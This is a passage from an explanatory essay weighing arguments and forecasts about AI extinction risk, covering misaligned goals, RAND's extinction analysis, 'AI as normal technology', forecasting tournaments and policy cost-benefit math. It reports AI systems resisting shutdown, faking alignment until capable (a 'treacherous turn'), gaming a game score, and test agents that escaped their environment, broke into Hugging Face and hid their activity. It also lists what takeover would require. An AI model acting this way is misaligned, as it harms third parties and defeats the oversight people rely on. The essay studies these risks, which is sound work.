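Recent events have supported the first step more than the others. Bengio and colleagues noted that companies were turning to general systems that act and pursue goals by themselves. Progress could speed up if AI systems took over improving AI, because each advance would help produce the next. According to a Reuters explainer carried by TimesLIVE, this is not fully happening yet. Anthropic reports that its coding tool produces most of the code in many of its internal projects. In a Princeton-led study, however, leading AI agents could do the engineering but struggled to identify worthwhile scientific ideas.

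There is reason to expect aims to diverge because developers do not write a modern AI system's aims into it line by line. They adjust the system through training until its behaviour scores well, and many different inner aims could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Humans evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplied energy, and when they became clever enough they invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who had observed only early humans could hardly have predicted that. Similarly, a system that was helpful in training might, with more power, pursue something that only resembled helpfulness during training.

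This is a stronger reason to doubt that training will produce exactly the intended aims than to think the result will be deadly. A system could have somewhat odd aims and still give human survival a good deal of weight. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very few of the aims a powerful system might have would be best served by keeping people alive. Perhaps the largest disagreement in the argument is whether that is true of systems trained on human writing and corrected by human raters.

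An AI system could resist correction without malice because, as the Reuters explainer puts it, "a switched-off system cannot finish its task". In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine told only to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Money, computing power and secrecy would help a system with nearly any task, and so would preventing people from changing its goal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports research in which AI systems have shown tendencies to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

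The incentive to stay switched on is strongest for a system that pursues an outcome over a long period. A system that answers a question and stops has little to gain from staying on, but companies are building long-running systems because they are more useful.

A capable system with the wrong aims would also have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. Grey and Segerie call it a "treacherous turn" when a system seems aligned in training but reveals other priorities once it is in use and capable enough. If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. Sceptics find this frustrating because an argument that discounts good behaviour in advance is hard to refute by experiment. Researchers can also test the argument by examining a system's internal workings, though they cannot yet read them reliably.

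Yudkowsky has long used chess to argue for the last step. A beginner who plays a grandmaster cannot say which moves will beat him, but he can be sure that he will lose. If an AI system were that much better than people at acting in the world, their inability to describe in detail how it would kill everyone would be little evidence that it couldn't. Optimists described in the Los Angeles Times answer that even the strongest AI would need people to build and operate things in the physical world, so authorities could easily crack down on the most dangerous attempts. Unlike a chess player, who can make any legal move, a computer program starts without hands, factories or an army.

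The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios's summary. Axios adds that to do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### RAND's search for a way AI could do it

RAND's researchers tested the fourth step by assuming the worst about the others. RAND (2024) had already assessed AI alongside asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the US Department of Homeland Security. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in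 which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of society.

They rejected the nuclear route, for the reasons given earlier. Pathogens remained a plausible threat if something could also kill the people in isolated communities. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that releasing an amount smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave no habitable place on Earth. An AI system would have to organise production on that scale without international monitors catching it, which looks like the least plausible step in this scenario.

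In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI system would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its objective and to control the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would have to conceal what it was doing for long enough and persuade people to help. It would also have to keep running without people, because some of the killing would come after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that an AI system lacking any one of these would fail.

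An AI system that killed everyone would have to keep running without people, which is a serious obstacle. AI systems depend on power stations, repair crews and chip factories, so it would soon lose its hardware unless robots could do the work. General-purpose robots are a long way behind software, which gives people some protection for now. This protection would disappear if robots became good and common enough.

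The report's findings are mixed, though many readers may take it as a debunking because of the subtitle of Vermeer's article, "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy". Two of the three routes remained physically possible, and Vermeer accepts that somebody could create an AI system with all four capabilities, "perhaps even unintentionally". The team showed that such an extinction would be immensely difficult to carry out and could not happen by accident. A sceptic can use that against anyone who treats AI extinction as the natural result of a mistake, but it is less useful against Yudkowsky and Soares, who describe a system that would be very good at difficult things.

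The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about these dangers, criticised the report's framing in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It sees no reason why a system much cleverer than the researchers would keep to the three methods they had thought of. It also argues that conquest takes far less killing than extinction. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. The group says an AI system that had gained control in this way could kill everyone later, by any method and over any length of time. The system would not need robots at first, since it could hire or deceive people.

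One commenter complained that the reply unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to methods of extinction, and that a hostile AI would have only a limited set of tools. The complaint is fair as a defence of the report, but it doesn't answer the point about the order of events. The occupation of the Netherlands shows why the order matters. Most Dutch people survived because the occupiers did not set out to kill them, while most Dutch Jews, whom the occupiers did set out to kill, did not survive. Once people have lost control, their survival depends mainly on the goals of the system in control, and we can learn little about those goals from calculations about warheads and pathogens.

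Killing everyone by surprise while people still run the world looks extremely hard for an AI. Extinction after a gradual loss of control would avoid most of the physical obstacles, but it depends on the second step of the argument, that the AI's aims leave no room for people.

Researchers at RAND have since tried a different approach. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. They treat AI as something that can grow and spread through a system, so their approach does not require imagining the plans of a single hostile machine.

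### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep AI under control long before there is any question of it killing everyone. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people and institutions adapted. They argue that even if AI keeps improving, a better laboratory method still has to become a product, and people then have to reorganise their work around it.

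Factories did not benefit much from electricity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each round of testing on public roads could add only a little more risk than the one before. Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is slower still. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition.

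Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the chess comparison. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people get most of theirs from tools, including AI. They argue that few real tasks are so constrained by human limits that AI could far outperform people who use such tools. In their view, the pessimists assume that nobody can stop capable systems from gaining power, and so rely on giving those systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power by having companies give each system only the access it needs, monitor what it does, and build in automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when share prices crash.

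They argue that nobody would put the paperclip machine in charge. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before it ran anything important. They acknowledge that some systems pursue a score too literally, such as a program that circled in a boat-racing game to collect points and never finished the race. They think such systems would prove useless in the real world before they became dangerous. They regard the risk of systems hiding their aims as an engineering problem, and say AI can also help detect such deception.

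The essay describes an estimate of the median outcome, while warnings of extinction are mostly about much worse outcomes. Someone could accept nearly all its claims about a typical future and still worry about the worst 5% of futures. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that the subject involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. This omission matters because armed forces control the most destructive weapons in the world and may accept risks that a hospital would not.

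The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. The group also rejects the category of "speculative" risk, Narayanan and Kapoor's term for a danger whose true probability may be zero and which research could confirm or rule out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the question. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because astronomers had a telescope to track the asteroid and knew when it might hit, and nobody has an equivalent instrument for measuring the aims of a future AI system.

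Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, says that events have falsified the essay's predictions in these areas or soon will. The prediction about persuasion matters more here because RAND's scenario needs human helpers. It is also quite narrow. Getting people to change an opinion or give to charity would not refute it, since people often do both willingly. The reply grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

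*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, cautions against reading too much into any single event. The guide says it is strange that readers had warmed to the thesis that AI is a normal technology because one new model, GPT-5, was a disappointment. The same caution applies when a new model impresses people.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of its agents for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to look for solutions to the test. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that most of their attempts failed but that they gained administrative access to internal systems. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models or software. According to Reuters, the agents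 tried to hide their activity, and OpenAI did not notice until well afterwards.

People who fear loss of control can fairly say that this was a small case of the second and third steps. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but they broke rules and evaded oversight while pursuing an ordinary goal. It also happened during testing, which fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's risks lie mainly in deployment and their expectation that systems will be proven in less critical settings first. It was not the only case. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology counts three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models and asks whether the leading developers have crossed a shared threshold of capability.

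Sceptics can fairly reply that the agents were pursuing only a test result, had no means of killing anyone, and left records that investigators could study. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the break-in with the Morris worm, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the internet in 1988 and led to the first emergency response team for computer security. On this view, an accident that does little harm and that people can understand is useful preparation for a worse one. But the paper also notes that the network of response teams took nearly two decades to build, until about 2005, and warns that there will not be that much time now.

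## How far the probability estimates can be trusted

A technology that could kill everyone may still be very unlikely to do so. Insurers can calculate the chance of a house fire by counting houses and past fires, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so researchers have to estimate the probability of extinction some other way.

Many researchers give estimates based on their own judgment, such as Bostrom's 25% and Ord's 1 in 6. Each number shows how confident one well-informed person is. Others can dispute these estimates but have no way to check them.

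Other researchers break the disaster into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, used this method to put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates mainly argues that an average can mislead when people are very unsure about the steps. Suppose a disaster takes three steps, and the chance of each is either 10% or 90%, but we can't tell which. The average risk is 12.5%. But in seven of the eight possible combinations the risk is below 10%, and in four of them it is below 1%. Most of the average comes from the one combination in which all three steps are likely. Bates concludes that the true risk is probably below 3%. This offers little reassurance to anyone who has to decide now, because they don't know which combination they are in, and the average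 already accounts for that uncertainty.

Most estimates cited today come from asking many people the same question. The organisers often let participants read each other's reasons and revise their answers, then report either the average or the median (the middle answer).

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known exercise of this kind is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored until then, so FRI also tried rewarding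 people for correctly predicting the other participants' answers.

Experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the four-month tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

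Superforecasters and experts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the AI experts. People who gave a high figure for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each danger.

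Careful people also disagree about which dangers are worst. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pandemics were more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

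The experts who took part may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take the subject seriously. Several participants later blamed the lack of agreement on the format, in which teams of mostly anonymous users argued through written comments. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies.

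A more basic worry is that estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In a survey of the public that FRI ran alongside the tournament, answers were about a million times lower when it asked for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for a percentage. People who answer in percentages may feel that 1% is the lowest reasonable answer. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the experts and superforecasters were probably much less affected, because the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter, because the two groups' estimates for AI differ only by a factor of eight.

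### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions about the near future. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* later scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of it, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

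But the forecasters expected too much from green technology, so they didn't underrate technology in general. The median superforecaster thought machines would be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert thought 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was about 10,000 tonnes.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule.

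The correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every hazard. FRI had hoped the questions would show whose long-range views to trust, but neither the sceptics nor the alarmed can claim the better record. The test was also weak, because it had only 38 questions and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with judging an unprecedented event. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

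### What keeps the two sides apart

FRI tried a smaller and more intensive discussion in April and May 2023, this time only about AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which FRI published in 2024, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

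At the start of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the project's arguments weren't the reason.

FRI looked for an explanation of the disagreement. Misunderstanding was not a good one, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The two sides also disagreed little about whether AI would become powerful, as both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100.

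They disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that led to human extinction, thought that killing everyone would stay difficult, and expected society to respond better to the danger. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that period.

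These differences came from two starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than they were. It was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

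One reader of the results thought this should embarrass the concerned group. Long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, the reader wrote, and an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another reader pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can just point to the past. The first reader's objection has some force, but the tournament scores weaken it, because the superforecasters as a group were no more accurate than the experts, and AI surprised them more.

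The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer to one of these top questions would, on average, narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they had seen in 2023, though it involved neither self-copying nor resistance to shutdown.

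### What the current figures measure

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a continuing FRI survey in which 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations answer new questions every month. FRI puts many of the same questions to superforecasters and the public. In the ninth round (Wave 9), which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, FRI asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

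*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI's account of Wave 9, gives the median expert's answers under two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Insider.gr, relaying a Bloomberg article, gives the answers when FRI specified neither scenario.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
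|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median expert, pace not specified | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster, pace not specified | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

All of these estimates are for disasters that kill at least about 800 million people, not for extinction, and such a disaster could still leave most people alive. In the 2022 tournament, which covered all causes, the median expert thought extinction was about a third as likely as a catastrophe of this size, and the median superforecaster thought it was about a ninth as likely. Quoting the 10% figure as the chance that AI kills everyone repeats the mistake of those who misquoted Rees.

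A single median also hides disagreement between the experts and each expert's own uncertainty, which each accounted for about half of the total variation in the panel's first results. Wording has caused problems here too. FRI revised the report it released with *Introducing LEAP* after readers found that it had misdescribed a question about predicting other people's judgments.

Both groups think much smaller AI disasters are likely. The median expert in Wave 9 gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters were less worried than the experts about the worst outcome but slightly more worried about this lesser one, so they don't seem to dismiss AI risk in general.

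*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look far more alarming. Between September and November 2025, researchers on a project based at MIT asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new safeguards, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

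That is about seventy times the Wave 9 experts' 0.3% for 2030, but "catastrophe" means something much milder here. An event counted if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. FRI's threshold is 800 times as many deaths, and a disaster could meet the $100 billion threshold without killing anyone. The Wave 9 experts expected losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to rise from $21 billion in 2025 to $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress was slow. Cumulative losses would then pass $100 billion before 2030, although AI would be responsible for only part of them.

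Averaging also raises the MIT figures. If nine people say 1% and the tenth says 90%, the median is 1% but the average is almost 10%. FRI reports medians, but Saeri and colleagues report averages, and their experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes. Some experts had put themselves forward, and all of them rated only risks in their own areas, where they might be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

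They also warn against adding the risks together. If each of the 18 had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But the same event could cause several of these catastrophes, and the experts did not estimate the combined risk.

The study is more useful for comparing risks and for showing how much experts expect safeguards to help. When the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and their estimate for AI systems pursuing the wrong goals fell from about 17% to 9%. None of the estimates for the 24 risks fell below 5%.

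### Whether governments should use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only personal judgment to offer someone who doubts the number. No past events are similar enough to estimate the risk from, and there is no well-tested theory of how AI and society will develop, like the one astronomers use to calculate the risk from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government needs reasons it can defend in public before it imposes burdensome restrictions, and that a guess is not such a reason, even when it is written as a percentage.

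They don't think a good forecasting record solves this, because rare events hardly ever test a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose one person gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. If none happens, the second person looks more accurate, but that result had a 37% chance even if the first person was right. FRI's scores support this part of the argument, since they did not show whose long-range estimates to believe.

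The usual reply is that a government makes an estimate even if it refuses to write one down. If it declines to spend $10 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster, it is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below 1 in 1,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the government's position to that of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large trials to rely on either, but someone still had to decide whether to launch. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to use rough probabilities because they have nothing better.

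*Big Bang, Low Bar* also answers a worry that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins any argument by pairing a tiny probability with a big enough disaster. It replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. People do claim such probabilities, but the reply doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that these estimates are unreliable.

Others defend the practice of forecasting more than any particular forecast. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that explicit probabilities let people see over time who predicts AI progress well, and that they can be used alongside other tools, such as scenario planning. One reader could take "a serious risk" to mean 1% and another 40%, and stating numbers would at least reveal that they disagree.

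Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, pointed out that uncertainty also counts against the essay's own argument. The essay claims that strict limits on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, including very low ones. This is sensible, and most people who worry about AI would support many of the same policies. But it doesn't settle what to do about measures that are justified only if the risk is high, such as a long halt to development. Their argument shows that a figure like 5% is too weak a basis for such a measure by itself, but not that the true figure is low.

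### Why a very low estimate can be wrong

Low estimates have a weakness of their own. If a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the likeliest way for the disaster to happen may be that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then:

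P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can provide only P(X|A), the chance of the disaster if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the chance of the disaster if the argument has a serious flaw.

Suppose a report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the reader's total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

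An error rate of one in a thousand is reasonable to assume. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of four to eight million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tonnes because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

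The authors applied the formula to particle colliders, machines that smash atoms or smaller particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, in New York State, in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also had evidence from nature, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the Moon or stars.

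The physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues used the evidence from the stars to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. Their argument had around 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that Dar's team calculated.

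The safety case had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, which is the same kind of evidence that raised the problem of the anthropic shadow. The experts who wrote and reviewed the case missed this, and RHIC had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed it. They corrected for it and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

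The physicist Adrian Kent had already criticized the reviews on other grounds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). The numbers from the natural evidence were upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. But the physicists had presented these limits as reassuring in themselves. Dar and colleagues had calculated an upper limit of 1 in 50 million over RHIC's planned ten years. With six billion people then alive, a risk that high would mean an average of 120 deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

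Dar and colleagues even said it was safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the risk were as high as their upper bound, the Earth would probably not last that long. A separate review, by Wit Busza and colleagues, at first said that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". Busza's group removed such remarks after Kent complained. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked anyone to reconsider its permission to run the machine. In 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version of the review.

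Kent compared the reviews with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk to the few people most exposed below one in a million. He calculated that applying the same standard to the whole population would mean keeping the yearly risk of destroying the Earth below one in a million billion. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better objection is that Kent's method leaves out the benefits of the research. Kent partly accepted this, but replied that benefits could only justify taking a risk, not make it negligible.

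The physicists who reviewed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine that CERN opened near Geneva in 2008, took a more robust approach. The main worry was that the collider might create a black hole. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar ones that got trapped inside the Earth long ago. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. A disaster would need all three arguments to fail. If they were independent and each had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. Arguments about the same physics are never completely independent, so the real figure is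 higher, but several partly separate arguments are still much safer than one.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than one in 10^40 in a talk at Oxford. Human reasoning is not reliable enough to support a probability that low.

A weakness of the formula is that nobody knows P(X|not A). In the example above, if the chance of disaster after a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the report's figure would only double. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea of the right value for the LHC. Critics have also worried that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely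 to cause a disaster. Physicists had, however, proposed a way that a collider could cause one.

The same reasoning applies to estimates about AI. The median sceptic in FRI's collaboration finished at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant at 20%. A sceptic who gave the concerned group even a 1 in 10 chance of being right would have to put the risk at about 2%. To stay at 0.12%, the sceptic has to be more than 99% sure that the other group is wrong, even though eight weeks of argument did not settle the question.

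Very high estimates are just as sensitive to possible errors in the argument behind them. Someone might have an argument that AI is 99% likely to kill everyone. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the overall estimate falls to 52%. Similarly, a concerned participant who thought the sceptics were as likely to be right as wrong would have to lower a 20% estimate to about 10%.

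## What follows for action now

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that would help across a wide range of probability estimates can be tried out with numbers.

If a disaster would kill a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, the expected death toll is 8.2 million at a 1% chance and 82,000 at a 0.01% chance. The 1% figure is not extreme, since FRI's median superforecaster gave AI alone more than a 2% chance of causing such a disaster by 2100.

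Whether to act also depends on what a precaution costs and how much it helps. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth. If the risk is 1%, the programme would save 820,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,000 each. If the risk is 0.01%, it would save 8,200, at about $1.2 million each. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give the US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving one life as $11.8 million. By that standard, the programme is worthwhile in both cases. A $1 trillion programme with the same effect would be worthwhile at 1%, but at 0.01% it would cost $122 million per life, about ten times the department's figure.

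At 0.01%, whether the cheap programme is worth funding depends on whose lives are counted. Only about 330 of the 8,200 people saved would be American. A US government that counted only American lives would be paying $30 million for each one saved, and should decline unless other countries shared the cost.

Even at a 1% probability, the expected death toll from catastrophe is not enough to justify putting it ahead of other problems. Spread over a century, 8.2 million expected deaths come to 82,000 a year, while malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. Putting catastrophe first would require unusually cheap precautions, a higher probability, or a reason to count losses beyond the deaths themselves.

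### The case from people alive today

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They apply the method American agencies ordinarily use to judge safety rules. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average.

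Two researchers, relying mostly on Ord's estimates, put the chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people at 17% over a hundred years, or about 1.85% in a decade. On those figures, an American alive today would be about ten times as likely to die in such a catastrophe over the next decade as in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, safer laboratories, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the department uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. They discount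 that by 7% a year for ten years because the benefit comes later, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds the cost.

The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which the authors defend mainly by calling it a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package must lower the risk by about 0.06 points to break even. If the risk is 1.85%, that means removing about a thirtieth of it. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the package must remove a third of the risk, which is a lot to expect from research grants and wastewater monitoring. If they are a hundred times too high, the package fails even if it removes the risk completely, and this remains true with the department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate.

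The pandemic measures are worth funding even if no disease could ever cause human extinction. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the package costs.

Little in the package stops anyone from developing a technology. The argument for it is a good reason to spend money on safety research and defences, but it gives hardly any support to a long halt in AI development, which would have different kinds of downsides.

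### Counting the people who would never be born

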